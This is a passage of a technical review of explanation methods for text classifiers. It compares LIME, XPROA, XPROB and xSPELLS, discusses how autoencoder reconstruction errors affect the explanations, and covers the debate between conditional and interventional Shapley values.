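XPROA then fits a linear model, as LIME does, giving more weight to texts closer to the original. The model has a coefficient for every word in the neighbourhood, including words not in the original. SOCRAT's regression ignores words that its VAE adds to a sentence, whereas XPROA estimates and reports their influence.

Words from outside the text can reveal faults that deletion would miss. A random forest classified the Yelp review "fries are n't worth coming back" as positive. LIME and XPROA both identified "worth" as the main reason, which suggests that the forest did not account for the negation. XPROA also showed that "not", which does not appear in the review, had a strong negative influence. The forest could therefore detect negation from "not" but not from "n't", and replacing "n't" with "not" reversed the label.

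For "the desserts were very bland", XPROA listed "sausage" and "rooms" among the most important words from outside the sentence, although neither expresses an opinion. The neural network rated "the sausage were very good" as negative. It rated "the rooms were very good" as positive with a confidence of only 0.56, compared with 0.91 for the same sentence about desserts. Cai and colleagues checked the training data and found that both words appeared fewer than 20 times in 20,000 reviews. "Sausage" was more than four times as common in negative reviews as in positive ones, and "rooms" was twice as common. The network had apparently learned to treat them as signs of a complaint.

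The training data confirmed the suspicion, which is good evidence that outside words can help with debugging. However, XPROA can only find such a word if the autoencoder generates it.

### XPROB: editing real sentences by counting word pairs

XPROA explains one neural network using another, which is hard to inspect. Cai and colleagues therefore developed XPROB, which needs no neural generator. It takes the 80 differently labelled real texts whose words are most similar to the original's and gradually works the original's words into them.

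To add a word $w$, XPROB considers inserting it at each position or putting it in place of one or more existing words. It picks the edit with the highest score:

$$e^{-r}\; P(w \mid \text{previous word})\; P(w \mid \text{next word})$$

Here $r$ is the number of words the edit removes. The first probability is the share of texts containing the previous word in which $w$ directly follows it. The second is the share of texts containing the next word in which $w$ directly precedes it. XPROB gives word pairs that never occur a tiny probability instead of zero.

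Suppose XPROB wants to add "bland" to "the desserts were good". In an invented collection, "bland" follows "were" in 0.2% of the texts with "were", and 0.1% of all texts end in "bland". Replacing "good" with "bland" scores 0.37 × 0.002 × 0.001, or about 0.0000007. Inserting "bland" before "good" removes no words, so the factor of 0.37 doesn't apply. However, "bland good" never occurs in the collection, and if that pair is given a probability of 0.00005, the score is 0.002 × 0.00005 = 0.0000001. Replacement scores higher, so XPROB produces "the desserts were bland".

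Anyone can retrace these steps, which require only a modest collection of texts. In one experiment, the explanations stopped improving once the collection reached about 5,000 texts. But XPROB uses only one word of context on each side, so its sentences are often ungrammatical. Its variants of the dessert review include "desserts were the very bland" and "the were very excellent desserts".

### Testing explanations by editing the text

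Cai and colleagues test an explanation by editing the original text and measuring the change in the classifier's confidence. They remove words that support the prediction and repeat words that oppose it. If the explanation method also scores words that aren't in the text, they insert those that oppose the prediction. They ignore words whose scores are below 0.1 in absolute value. The confidence drop is the total fall in the predicted label's probability after all the edits.

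The order of the edits matters for a second measure, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). It applies the edits one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring word, and averages the drops:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l}\bigl(f(x) - f(x^{(i)})\bigr)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the probability for the original text, $x^{(i)}$ is the text after the first $i$ edits, and $l$ is the number of edits.

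The invented classifier from the beginning gives "the desserts were very bland" a 0.90 probability of being negative. Deleting "bland" lowers this by 0.45, to 0.45, and then deleting "very" changes nothing, so the AOPC is (0.45 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.45. If an explanation ranks "very" first, the deletions lower the probability to 0.80 and then to 0.45. The total drop is the same, but the AOPC is (0.10 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.275.

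Cai and colleagues compared five methods on Yelp reviews and the titles of Amazon reviews, using a random forest and a neural network as classifiers for each dataset. They adapted ABELE to text and gave xSPELLS, ABELE and XPROA the same autoencoder. The table shows running times as ranges and the other results as averages over the four combinations of dataset and classifier.

| Method | Fidelity | Confidence drop | Drop per edit | AOPC | Seconds per explanation |
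|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.02–0.11 |
| xSPELLS | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 13–15 |
| ABELE | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 62–157 |
| XPROA | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 4–17 |
| XPROB | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.8–1.0 |

XPROA and XPROB have nearly twice the confidence drop of LIME. xSPELLS comes last despite its perfect fidelity, partly because the test requires a score for each word and xSPELLS only provides frequencies. The differences in fidelity between the other methods mean little, since each surrogate model is evaluated on a different neighbourhood.

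### Where the advantage over LIME comes from

Methods that can insert new words have an advantage in this test. Suppose the invented classifier also subtracts 0.40 when a text contains "delicious". If an explanation is limited to the review's words, deleting "very" and "bland" can lower the probability from 0.90 to 0.45. If another explanation also includes "delicious" as a word to insert, the probability falls to 0.05. Its confidence drop is 0.85 instead of 0.45, even if both explanations describe the original words equally well.

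Cai and colleagues acknowledge that outside words help XPROA and XPROB. The help seems considerable, because XPROA's average drop per edit is 0.31, only slightly above LIME's 0.28. For the neural network trained on Yelp reviews, LIME's drop per edit was higher than XPROA's, at 0.41 compared with 0.32. However, this measure has the opposite bias, because the total drop cannot exceed 1, so a method that makes more edits tends to have a smaller drop per edit.

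The 2021 paper includes a partial check, in which Cai and colleagues deleted up to three random words from each text and inserted a random word with a strong opposite sentiment. This lowered the confidence by 0.14 to 0.29, compared with 0.51 to 0.83 for XPROA, so inserting strong words is not enough by itself to match XPROA's effect. The random edits also did worse than LIME but beat xSPELLS in all four settings.

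A fairer comparison would be to delete words according to LIME's scores and then insert the same outside words that XPROA uses, or to restrict XPROA to the words of the original text. Neither paper reports such a test, so it is unclear whether XPROA identifies the important words in the original better than LIME.

The larger confidence drops seem to come from choosing good neighbours rather than from the neural generator. The adapted ABELE differs from XPROA only in how it searches the latent space, but its confidence drop is 0.36, compared with XPROA's 0.66. Its genetic algorithm often converged on a single sentence. For the dessert review, all five of its examples were the review itself. XPROB uses a completely different generator, but like XPROA, it starts from real counterexamples and moves towards the original. Its confidence drop is the same as XPROA's.

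XPROB's success also casts doubt on whether the variants need to be natural text, at least in these experiments. The random forests are a poor test of this because they receive only weighted word counts, so "desserts were the very bland" gives them the same input as the original review. The neural networks do process words in order, and XPROB's broken sentences still led to confidence drops of 0.61 and 0.82, compared with 0.57 and 0.83 for XPROA. But these were small networks that classified texts of about nine words on average, where a single adjective often decides the label. Larger models that depend more on sentence structure might give different results. In 2026, Mihaila and colleagues tested more recent classifiers and returned to fluent variants, which they had a large language model write.

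### Stability

Similar texts with similar predictions should get similar explanations. In 2021, Cai and colleagues compared a few short phrases and concluded that XPROA was more stable than LIME. For "great food", which the network classified as positive, LIME gave "food" a score of −0.24. For "horrible food", it gave "horrible" only 0.04, although the network classified the phrase as negative with certainty.

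Both scores would make sense if the network classifies the word "food" alone as negative. Deleting "great" would then reverse the label, while deleting "horrible" would not change it. A two-word phrase also leaves LIME with only three altered texts, one of them empty.

XPROA did worse than LIME in a more systematic test in the 2023 paper. Cai and colleagues combined ten positive and ten negative adjectives with ten nouns, and put each of the 200 pairs into five templates, such as "the soup is terrible" and "this is a very terrible soup". The network's confidence hardly varied between the templates. They then measured how consistent the adjective and noun scores were across each pair's five sentences, where 1 means that the two scores stayed in the same proportion.

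| Method | Similarity of scores |
|---|---|
| XPROB | 0.89 |
| ABELE | 0.86 |
| LIME | 0.82 |
| XPROA | 0.78 |

Cai and colleagues attribute XPROA's less consistent scores to the variety of its neighbourhoods. This variety lets XPROA find words like "sausage", but each new word adds a coefficient to the linear model, which can change the scores of the original words.

Lampridis and colleagues measured the stability of xSPELLS differently. For each text, they took the most similar text and the tenth most similar one, and compared how much the explanations changed relative to the distance between the texts:

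$$C = \frac{\text{change in explanation for the tenth} \;/\; \text{distance to the tenth}}{\text{change in explanation for the nearest} \;/\; \text{distance to the nearest}}$$

A value of 1 is ideal. In the 2022 paper, the averages were between 1.09 and 1.33 for xSPELLS and between 1.05 and 1.17 for LIME, so LIME was slightly more stable. But very unstable explanations can also score well. Suppose the explanations of any two texts have no words in common, so the change is always 1. If the nearest text is at a distance of 0.8 and the tenth at 0.9, $C$ is 0.8 / 0.9 = 0.89, about as close to 1 as many of the reported averages.

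### Running time and queries

LIME is far faster than the other methods because deleting words takes almost no time. Most of its running time goes into querying the black box. XPROA must also decode each new text with a neural network, and it can produce up to about 2,200 texts in a single round before removing duplicates. It took about 15 to 17 seconds to explain the random forests, which were slower to query, and 4 to 5 seconds to explain the neural networks.

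These times come from small classifiers running on a laptop. With a large model that takes a second or charges a fee per query, the number of queries would matter more than the time spent generating text. Cai and colleagues expect XPROB's running time to approach LIME's in such cases. xSPELLS looks slow in the table, but it only needs labels for its 200 neighbours, whereas LIME draws 5,000 samples by default.

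## What goes wrong when the autoencoder does not stay close to the text?

An explanation of one prediction needs variants that resemble the original text, a property called locality. A variational autoencoder (VAE) can write fluent variants that don't resemble the original. The KL penalty that makes its random samples fluent also limits how much the latent vector can record about the input. *Natural Language Generation with Neural Variational Models* (2018) describes accurate reconstruction and a good latent space as "conflicting objectives". In that paper, the VAEs that reproduced their input best typically wrote worse sentences from random latent vectors.

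### How much of a sentence fits into the latent vector

*On the Importance of the Kullback-Leibler Divergence Term in Variational Autoencoders* (Prokhorov, Shareghi and colleagues, 2019) treats the encoder as the sender of a message and the decoder as its receiver. The KL divergence, averaged over all sentences, is an upper limit on the information in the message.

This limit amounts to about five words for Optimus, the VAE built from BERT and GPT-2, and the decoder has to guess the rest. GPT-2's perplexity on Yelp reviews is about 23, which means that it is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 23 equally likely ones. Specifying that word takes ln 23, or 3.1 nats, and Optimus had a divergence of about 15 nats on the same reviews.

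Prokhorov and colleagues set the divergence to a chosen value $C$ by changing the training objective to

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\bigl[\log p(x|z)\bigr] - \bigl|\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\bigr) - C\,\bigr|$$

The table shows how well three of their VAEs reconstructed sentences from WebText, a collection of web pages. The scores are BLEU-2, the version of BLEU that counts words and word pairs.

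| KL divergence (nats) | Up to 10 words | 11–20 words | 21–30 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| 15 | 22 | 15 | 16 |
| 100 | 85 | 62 | 35 |

Even a limit of 100 nats was too low for the longer sentences, and raising the limit that far made random samples worse. With 3 nats, a VAE trained on children's books turned random latent vectors into simple sentences such as "oh, how can you do it, dear?", and two different vectors produced that same sentence. With 100 nats, it produced "it will get him to mrs. matilda and nothing to eat her long clothes". The encodings of real sentences no longer covered the prior well, so random vectors often fell where the decoder had not been trained. This matters for xSPELLS, which draws random vectors and keeps the nearest. SOCRAT should suffer less because it samples around a sentence's own encoding.

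The details that the latent vector keeps may not be the ones that affect a classifier's prediction. Bosc and Vincent (2020), in *Do sequence-to-sequence VAEs learn global features of sentences?*, measured which words the latent vector helped most to reconstruct and found that VAEs tend to memorise a sentence's first words and length. A VAE might then reconstruct "The desserts were very bland" as another five-word sentence that starts with "the", without necessarily keeping the complaint. Bosc and Vincent obtained latent vectors that predicted topic and sentiment better by using pretrained language models and designs that ignore word order, but these models recovered the first word and the length less accurately.

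### The reconstruction errors of xSPELLS

Lampridis and colleagues measured how far their autoencoders strayed from the original texts. They represented each text by TF-IDF weights, which are higher for words that are frequent in the text and lower for words that many texts contain. With $w_i$ for the weight of word $i$ in the original and $\tilde{w}_i$ for its weight in the decoded text, the reconstruction error is the cosine distance

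$$1 - \frac{\sum_i w_i \tilde{w}_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i \tilde{w}_i^2}}$$

The error is 0 if both texts have the same weights and 1 if they share no weighted words. For illustration, suppose "the" and "were" have a weight of 1, "very" 2, "good" 3, "desserts", "cakes" and "staff" 4, and "bland", "dry" and "rude" 5. An autoencoder that receives "the desserts were very bland" would then get these errors:

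| Decoded text | Error |
|---|---|
| the desserts were very good | 0.42 |
| the cakes were very dry | 0.87 |
| the staff were rude | 0.96 |

The errors that Lampridis and colleagues report are averages over the texts to be explained:

| Dataset | VAE trained on other texts | Fine-tuned Optimus | VAE trained on the texts to be explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| hate speech | 0.95–0.96 | 0.95 | 0.26 |
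| film reviews | 0.95–0.96 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| YouTube comments | – | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| political statements | – | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| questions | – | 0.80 | 0.33 |

The first column describes normal use, in which the autoencoder has not trained on the text it receives. Lampridis and colleagues saw signs of posterior collapse in this VAE, and raising the KL penalty gradually did not help enough, so they dropped it.

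The trade-off between fluency and closeness is probably not the only cause. This VAE was trained on only 1,049 tweets or 1,998 film reviews, and its error on unseen texts began to rise after about 30 passes through the data, a sign of overfitting. The low errors in the last column largely reflect memorisation. We can therefore infer little from the table about a VAE with plenty of suitable training data. Optimus had far more training data, but Li and colleagues stopped training while its reconstruction loss was still falling, so a longer run might have lowered its errors.

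### What is a neighbourhood at an error of 0.95?

xSPELLS looks for neighbours around the original text's latent vector. If the decoder turns that vector into "the staff were rude", the neighbourhood surrounds a complaint about staff, and the decision tree imitates the classifier there. The result may be an accurate explanation of the wrong text.

Lampridis and colleagues reply that Optimus generates texts with a similar meaning but different words, so they can be useful even when the error is high. The invented example supports part of this argument. "The cakes were very dry" is a close paraphrase but has an error of 0.87, while "the desserts were very good" reverses the opinion and has an error of only 0.42.

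Many of the printed neighbours share only their type of text with the original. For the question "what is money made of", Optimus produced "how many acres of space does a tennis ball occupy". For a statement about closing the US embassy to the Vatican, it produced "obama won a landslide in florida under democratic control".

One result supports the reply. A simple program that used the examples to predict the black box's label did about as well with Optimus as with the VAE that had memorised the texts. But the program compares words, so it can succeed whenever the examples contain words typical of a label. For instance, "subscribe" is typical of spam and can appear in an example that otherwise has little to do with the comment.

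Delaunay, Galárraga and Largouët (2024), in *Does It Make Sense to Explain a Black Box With Another Black Box?*, compared six methods that look for a similar text with a different label, using fake news headlines, text-message spam and film reviews. They measured changes in wording by the number of edits, and changes in meaning by the distance between Sentence-BERT embeddings, which place sentences with similar meanings close together. xSPELLS changed the texts most. It turned "Obama To Apply For Political Asylum In Moneygall" into "why most states are struggling to".

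An embedding distance should largely ignore changes in wording, so this is evidence against the reply. But the evidence covers only counterexamples, and Delaunay and colleagues had developed two of the competing methods themselves. Both methods replace individual words, so they tend to stay close to the original.

The surrogate model's fidelity can't be used to detect this problem, because it does not measure how far the neighbours are from the original text. For the random forest that classified hate speech, xSPELLS had a fidelity of 0.98 with the autoencoder whose error was 0.26, and 0.97 with Optimus, whose error was 0.95.

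A low reconstruction error does not guarantee close neighbours. The VAE trained on the questions to be explained had an error of only 0.33, but its neighbours for "what is money made of" included "what do i call a newborn kangaroo".

### Changing only the generator

Cai and colleagues tested how the generator affects XPROA, which searches between a text and others with a different label. They replaced its denoising adversarial autoencoder (DAAE) with a VAE, tried four latent sizes for each, and left the rest of the method unchanged. The black box was a neural network that classified Amazon review titles. They scored the explanations by AOPC, the average fall in the network's confidence over successive edits, where higher is better.

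| Generator | Latent dimensions | Reconstruction loss | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAAE | 32 | 11.77 | 0.373 |
| DAAE | 64 | 5.47 | 0.411 |
| DAAE | 96 | 4.18 | 0.435 |
| DAAE | 128 | 3.93 | 0.437 |
| VAE | 32 | 25.23 | 0.289 |
| VAE | 64 | 25.72 | 0.235 |
| VAE | 96 | 27.00 | 0.264 |
| VAE | 128 | 27.75 | 0.299 |
| none (LIME) | – | – | 0.331 |

XPROA did worse than LIME with every VAE, even though it could insert words from outside the original text, which was an advantage in this test. Cai and colleagues note that larger VAEs produced more realistic text but did not consistently improve the explanations.

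The reconstruction loss is the negative log-probability of the original text, apparently summed over a title of about 8.5 words. If so, the largest DAAE typically gave each correct word a probability of about 63%, and the VAEs only 4% to 5%. GPT-2, which has no latent vector, predicts words in Yelp reviews about as well as the VAEs predict words in titles, so the VAEs may have largely collapsed.

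The network rated "stay the hell away from this book" as negative with a confidence of 0.86. The DAAE's neighbours included "stay the hell away for this book" and "enjoy the movie away from this book", which are clumsy but keep much of the warning. The VAE's six printed neighbours share no word with the original except "the", and include "where s roy with the rest?" and "why is so many of these songs?".

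If none of the neighbours contain the word "hell", a linear surrogate cannot estimate how the word affects the classifier. Any coefficient for it would fit equally well, so a method that prefers small coefficients returns zero. A word that has no effect on the classifier's output also gets zero, so the reader cannot tell the two cases apart.

The experiment covers only one classifier, one dataset of very short texts, and generators with one recurrent layer each in the encoder and decoder. Cai and colleagues report one result per setting, and AOPC varied by 0.06 among the VAEs without a clear trend, so small differences may be noise. However, all four DAAEs beat all four VAEs, which would have a 1 in 70 chance of happening if the type of generator made no difference.

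A VAE with a weaker KL penalty would have been a fairer comparison, since Shen and colleagues had already found that a standard VAE hardly reconstructs Yelp reviews. The results show that a poor autoencoder can make an explanation worse, but not that every VAE will. The problem may be worse for longer texts, judging by the reconstruction scores of Prokhorov and colleagues. Newer autoencoders that use many latent vectors reconstruct long texts far better, but neither Cai and colleagues nor Lampridis and colleagues tested one.

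XPROA also needs the points between two encodings to decode into fluent text. Shen and colleagues tested an ordinary adversarial autoencoder that reproduced Yelp reviews almost perfectly. But between "fried dumplings are a must" and a longer version of the same sentence, it produced "the dumplings are a must if you worst".

### Rare words and biased samples

Rare words are especially likely to disappear. If the decoder assigns a word a probability of 1 in 10,000 without the latent vector, the vector must supply about 9.2 nats to make the word certain, which is more than half of a 15-nat limit. A word with a probability of 1 in 50 needs about 3.9 nats.

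Many generators also have a fixed vocabulary. To save memory, Lampridis and colleagues kept at most 5,000 words from each dataset for the VAEs they built, and added 1,000 common English words. A generator whose vocabulary lacks "Moneygall" cannot produce variants that keep this word, so it cannot show whether a headline's label depends on it. LIME can test this by deleting the word. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, some samples contained the unknown-word token, which makes the input unnatural again.

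The generator's training data also influence which words appear together in the variants. Suppose a classifier labels a sentence positive only when it contains words of praise. In the generator's training reviews, 80% of the sentences about a waitress contain praise, compared with 30% of those about a manager. If the variants follow this pattern, the classifier will label 80% of the variants with "waitress" and 30% of those with "manager" as positive. The word "waitress" then seems to raise the probability of a positive label by 50 percentage points compared with "manager", although the classifier doesn't use either word.

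A regression that includes the words of praise can correct this if enough variants break the pattern, but the lists of frequent words in xSPELLS cannot. Cai and colleagues warn that generative models often have biases and that a poor choice of generator could do harm beyond lowering the quality of explanations. They call for a certification process for generators used in explanation methods.

Suitable training data may also be hard to get. Cai and colleagues trained each generator on 200,000 texts of the same kind as the classifier's training texts, ten times as many as they used for the classifier. Someone who wants to explain a commercial classifier may not have such a collection.

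### One black box explaining another

Delaunay and colleagues call a method opaque if it changes a text $x$ by adding noise $\epsilon$ to its latent vector:

$$z = g^{-1}\bigl(g(x) + \epsilon\bigr)$$

Here $g$ is the encoder, $g^{-1}$ is the decoder, and $z$ is the new text. Nobody can say in words what a particular $\epsilon$ means, and a small $\epsilon$ may change the whole sentence. Transparent methods edit the words directly. One of them, Growing Net, replaces words with related ones from WordNet, a database of word meanings. Another, Growing Language, finds similar words with embeddings but still replaces them one at a time. Growing Language changed "This is one of Polanski's best films" to "This is one of Polanski's worst films". CounterfactualGAN, which works in a latent space, returned "this is one of shot kingdom intelligence' s all".

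An automatic fluency score did not detect such failures. Delaunay and colleagues used a GPT model to measure how predictable the texts were, and CounterfactualGAN scored best of the six methods.

Even though the generator is opaque, its individual examples can be checked. When XPROA reports that a network rated "the sausage were very good" as negative, anyone can submit the sentence to the network and confirm it. Readers cannot as easily check why the generator produced this sentence rather than others, and an attribution depends on the whole set of generated sentences. Cai and colleagues argue that this reliance on an opaque latent space may make explanations less trustworthy.

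They found their transparent method, XPROB, less sensitive to its resources than XPROA was. XPROB's AOPC stayed between 0.44 and 0.47 when the collection of texts it edits ranged from 2,000 to 80,000 texts, whereas XPROA's ranged from 0.24 to 0.44 with different generators. The comparison is uneven, because enlarging the collection is a milder change than switching to another type of generator.

### Checks before trusting an explanation

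These failures suggest several checks, most of which need few or no extra queries. The simplest is to decode the original text's latent vector and read the result. If important words are missing, the neighbourhood is probably in the wrong place. The black box should also give the reconstruction the same label as the original, with similar confidence. An average reconstruction error over a dataset cannot replace checking each text, because the autoencoder may handle some texts much better than others.

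Word overlap shows whether the neighbours contain enough evidence about each word. Suppose a share $p$ of $n$ neighbours keeps a word, and the black box's outputs otherwise vary with a standard deviation of $s$. The difference between the average outputs with and without the word then has a standard error of about

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}}$$

With 400 neighbours and $s = 0.3$, the standard error is 0.03 for a word that half of the neighbours keep and 0.15 for one that only 1% keep, so a score of 0.1 for the second word could easily be due to chance. If all or none of the neighbours keep a word, there is nothing to compare, and the explanation should mark the score as missing rather than zero.

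Fidelity can be high simply because most neighbours have the same label. If 190 of 200 neighbours share a label, a surrogate that always predicts it has a fidelity of 0.95. XPROA balances the labels, but Lampridis and colleagues switched off the balancing step of xSPELLS for Optimus. The fidelity of 0.97 to 0.98 with Optimus is therefore hard to judge without knowing the share of each label.

The labels can also reveal a lack of locality. Before any rebalancing, each label's share among the neighbours should usually differ from its share among completely random samples from the generator. If the shares match for text after text, the generator may be ignoring its input.

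The last check is to repeat the explanation with different random seeds and with another generator. Drawing new samples from the same generator shows only how much the scores depend on the samples, but retraining it from a new random start can change the latent space. *A Variational AutoEncoder for Transformers with Nonparametric Variational Information Bottleneck* (2022) compares several Transformer-based VAEs over five training runs each. Its new model balanced reconstruction and generation less well than some of the others, and the quality of its random sentences varied more between runs.

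If "bland" gets a score of 0.42 with one generator and 0.03 with another, the overlap counts may show that the second rarely kept the word. But agreement between two generators doesn't guarantee that their scores are right. Two collapsed generators could both give every word a score near zero, and two generators trained on the same reviews could both link "waitress" with praise. At least one of the generators should therefore be trained on different data.

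## Should explanations be limited to realistic inputs?

Even with a perfect generator, researchers would still have to decide what an attribution should measure. Realistic variants follow the patterns of real text, so a word such as "waitress" can get credit for the praise that often appears with it. Breaking these patterns removes the false credit but requires texts that people rarely or never write. Researchers have debated this choice mostly for Shapley values and tabular data, where they can compute small cases exactly.

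### Two ways to fill in missing features

Shapley values depend on a value function $v(S)$, which represents the model's output when only the features in $S$ (such as words or table columns) are known. Because the model needs a complete input, both sides of the debate fill in the missing features many times and average the outputs, but they disagree about where the values should come from.

The conditional value function takes them from cases that match the known features:

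$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

The interventional value function takes them from all cases, whether or not they fit the known features:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

Here $x_S$ stands for the known values and $X_{\bar S}$ for the missing ones. If a loan applicant is 20 years old, the conditional version fills in the work experience of other 20-year-olds, while the interventional version may fill in 30 years of experience. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for conditional values, notes that researchers now often call the interventional version "marginal".

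Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, illustrate the difference with a model that outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. In the data, $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, and each is 1 half the time, so only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) ever occur. For the input (1, 1), the value functions are:

| Known features | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
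| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 1/2 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

They differ only when $x_2$ alone is known. The conditional version infers that $x_1$ must also be 1. The interventional version sets $x_1$ to 0 half the time and so gives the model the impossible input (0, 1). Averaging over the two orders in which the features can join gives

$$\phi_1^{\text{int}} = \tfrac12\bigl[(1-\tfrac12)+(1-\tfrac12)\bigr] = \tfrac12, \qquad \phi_2^{\text{int}} = \tfrac12\bigl[(\tfrac12-\tfrac12)+(1-1)\bigr] = 0$$

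$$\phi_1^{\text{cond}} = \tfrac12\bigl[(1-\tfrac12)+(1-1)\bigr] = \tfrac14, \qquad \phi_2^{\text{cond}} = \tfrac12\bigl[(1-\tfrac12)+(1-1)\bigr] = \tfrac14$$

Both pairs add up to 1/2, the difference between the output and its average. The conditional values give half the credit to a feature the model does not use.

The interventional split depends entirely on how the model responds to impossible inputs. Suppose another model gives the same outputs for (0, 0) and (1, 1), but returns $a$ for (1, 0) and $b$ for (0, 1). Its interventional values are

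$$\phi_1^{\text{int}} = \tfrac14 + \tfrac{a-b}{4}, \qquad \phi_2^{\text{int}} = \tfrac14 - \tfrac{a-b}{4}$$

A model that copies $x_1$ has $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, and a model that copies $x_2$ has $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. For every such model, the conditional values are 1/4 each. Neither impossible input appears in the training data, so $a$ and $b$ may depend on chance details of training. Hase and colleagues raised the same objection to deleting words.

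### "San Francisco"

Fixed phrases create the same situation in text. Suppose half of the texts in a collection contain "San Francisco", and neither word appears without the other. A classifier labels a text as about the city whenever it contains "Francisco", and ignores "San". The interventional values are 1/2 for "Francisco" and 0 for "San", while the conditional values are 1/4 each. Finding out that "San" has no effect requires testing the classifier on odd texts such as "a flight to Francisco".

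This matters when the classifier receives texts that contain one word without the other. It would label an article about the painter Francisco Goya as being about the city. Readers could predict this mistake from the interventional values but not from the conditional values, which would be the same for a classifier that used only "San".

Real collections usually contain some texts where one word appears without the other. Suppose half of the texts contain "San", and half of those continue with "Francisco" and half with "Diego". The interventional values are 3/4 for "Francisco" and 0 for "San", and the conditional values are 5/8 for "Francisco" and 1/8 for "San". "San" still gets conditional credit because it makes "Francisco" more likely, but much less than before.

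Scoring a fixed phrase as one unit avoids the conflict. If "San" and "Francisco" always occur together, the phrase gets 1/2 under either definition, but the score no longer shows which word the classifier uses.

### The case for realistic inputs

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue that interventional values test a model on inputs where its behaviour is uncontrolled and irrelevant to its use. The data manifold is the set of inputs that can really occur, so they call conditional values "on-manifold" and interventional values "off-manifold". For images of handwritten digits, the interventional method combines pixels from different images into shapes that nobody would write. A model's response to such unnatural inputs may misrepresent how it treats real ones.

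They tested both kinds of value on 10,000 artificial data points with 20 numbers each. In 99% of the points, all 20 numbers were close to 0 or all were close to 1. The other 1% were outliers, in which the first five numbers were close to 0 and the rest close to 1, or the reverse. An isolation forest, a model that detects outliers, identified all of them. An explanation counted as correct if the first five numbers got the five highest scores.

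The interventional explanations were wrong for about a quarter of the outliers when the data had little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional explanations were wrong far less often. Combining an ordinary point near 0 with one near 1 produces an outlier, so the detector was reacting to the method's own changes.

Conditional values also have a clear meaning. If a model's predicted probabilities match the true ones, the conditional value function equals the probability of the label given only the known features. Frye and colleagues checked this with a random forest that predicted whether people had taken LSD from their use of ten other drugs. They trained a separate forest for each of the 1,024 combinations of these drugs and measured how much accuracy each drug added. The results agreed with the conditional values averaged over the dataset and differed from the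 interventional ones.

Both experiments test explanations against the data. In the first, an explanation scores well if it finds the unusual numbers, and in the second, if it finds the informative drugs. Neither experiment shows which inputs a particular forest uses in its calculation, which is what the other side wants to know.

### The case for impossible inputs

Janzing and colleagues base their argument on the difference between a feature in the world and an input to a program. A person's age and work experience are related, but a programmer can change the number in one field and leave the other alone. In the $do$ notation for values that someone sets instead of observing,

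$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

where $Y$ is the program's output. The right-hand side is the interventional value function. The equation holds whatever causes what in the world, because only the inputs cause the output.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version and used the interventional one as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional version is the right quantity, and that trying to approximate the conditional one more closely makes explanations worse.

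Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, object that conditional values violate a requirement called Dummy, under which a feature that never affects the output must score zero. They warn that someone checking a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it uses a forbidden feature. In their test, a linear model of diabetes progression used three of ten features, but the other seven also got nonzero conditional values.

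They also showed that conditional values can be unstable when estimated directly from data. If no two patients have the same blood pressure, weight or any other measurement, a single measurement identifies the patient, and all features get equal scores regardless of the model. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data was enough to cause this. A good generator could solve this problem, but even perfect conditional values would give credit to unused features.

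Each value function has its own Shapley values, so their uniqueness doesn't settle the debate. Sundararajan and Najmi also found an error in Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness result. The three requirements don't guarantee uniqueness, because scores from adding the features in one fixed order meet them too. The result also needs symmetry, which requires equal scores for features that contribute equally.

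Janzing and colleagues supported their argument with experiments on linear models. They took the correct attribution for each feature to be its coefficient multiplied by the feature's distance from its mean, and interventional values came much closer to this than conditional ones. But for a linear model, this product is exactly the interventional value. Like Frye and colleagues, they measured success by a standard that the other side rejects.

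### Does the choice depend on the purpose?

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that each kind of value suits a different purpose. Interventional values describe what a particular model does, and conditional values also describe the relationships in the data.

Their first example is an applicant who wants to know why a bank's model rejected a loan. They trained a logistic regression on records from the lender LendingClub to predict which borrowers would default. For each applicant, they set up to ten features to the average, starting with the one that had the highest Shapley value. Ranking features by interventional values lowered the predicted risk far more than ranking them by observational values. This result follows from the definition, because setting a feature to its mean in this model changes the log-odds of default by exactly its interventional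 value. The interventional values still answer the applicant's question about the model, as long as one feature can change without the others.

The second example is a search for genes that determine how a cancer responds to a drug. Chen and colleagues used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. A sparse linear model tends to use one gene from a group of correlated genes and give the others no weight. Conditional values spread the credit across the group, and ranking genes by these values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values.

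Switching to Elastic Net, a type of regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, made the conditional values unnecessary because it achieved similar results with interventional values. Fitting Elastic Net took seconds, while estimating the quantities needed for the conditional values took six hours.

The credit that conditional values give to unused features can also be useful. Chen and colleagues trained a model on health data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years. Body mass index was not an input, but it still got conditional credit because it correlates with inputs such as waist circumference. Conditional values could likewise reveal that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive attribute its developers left out. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that checking the correlations directly would also work.

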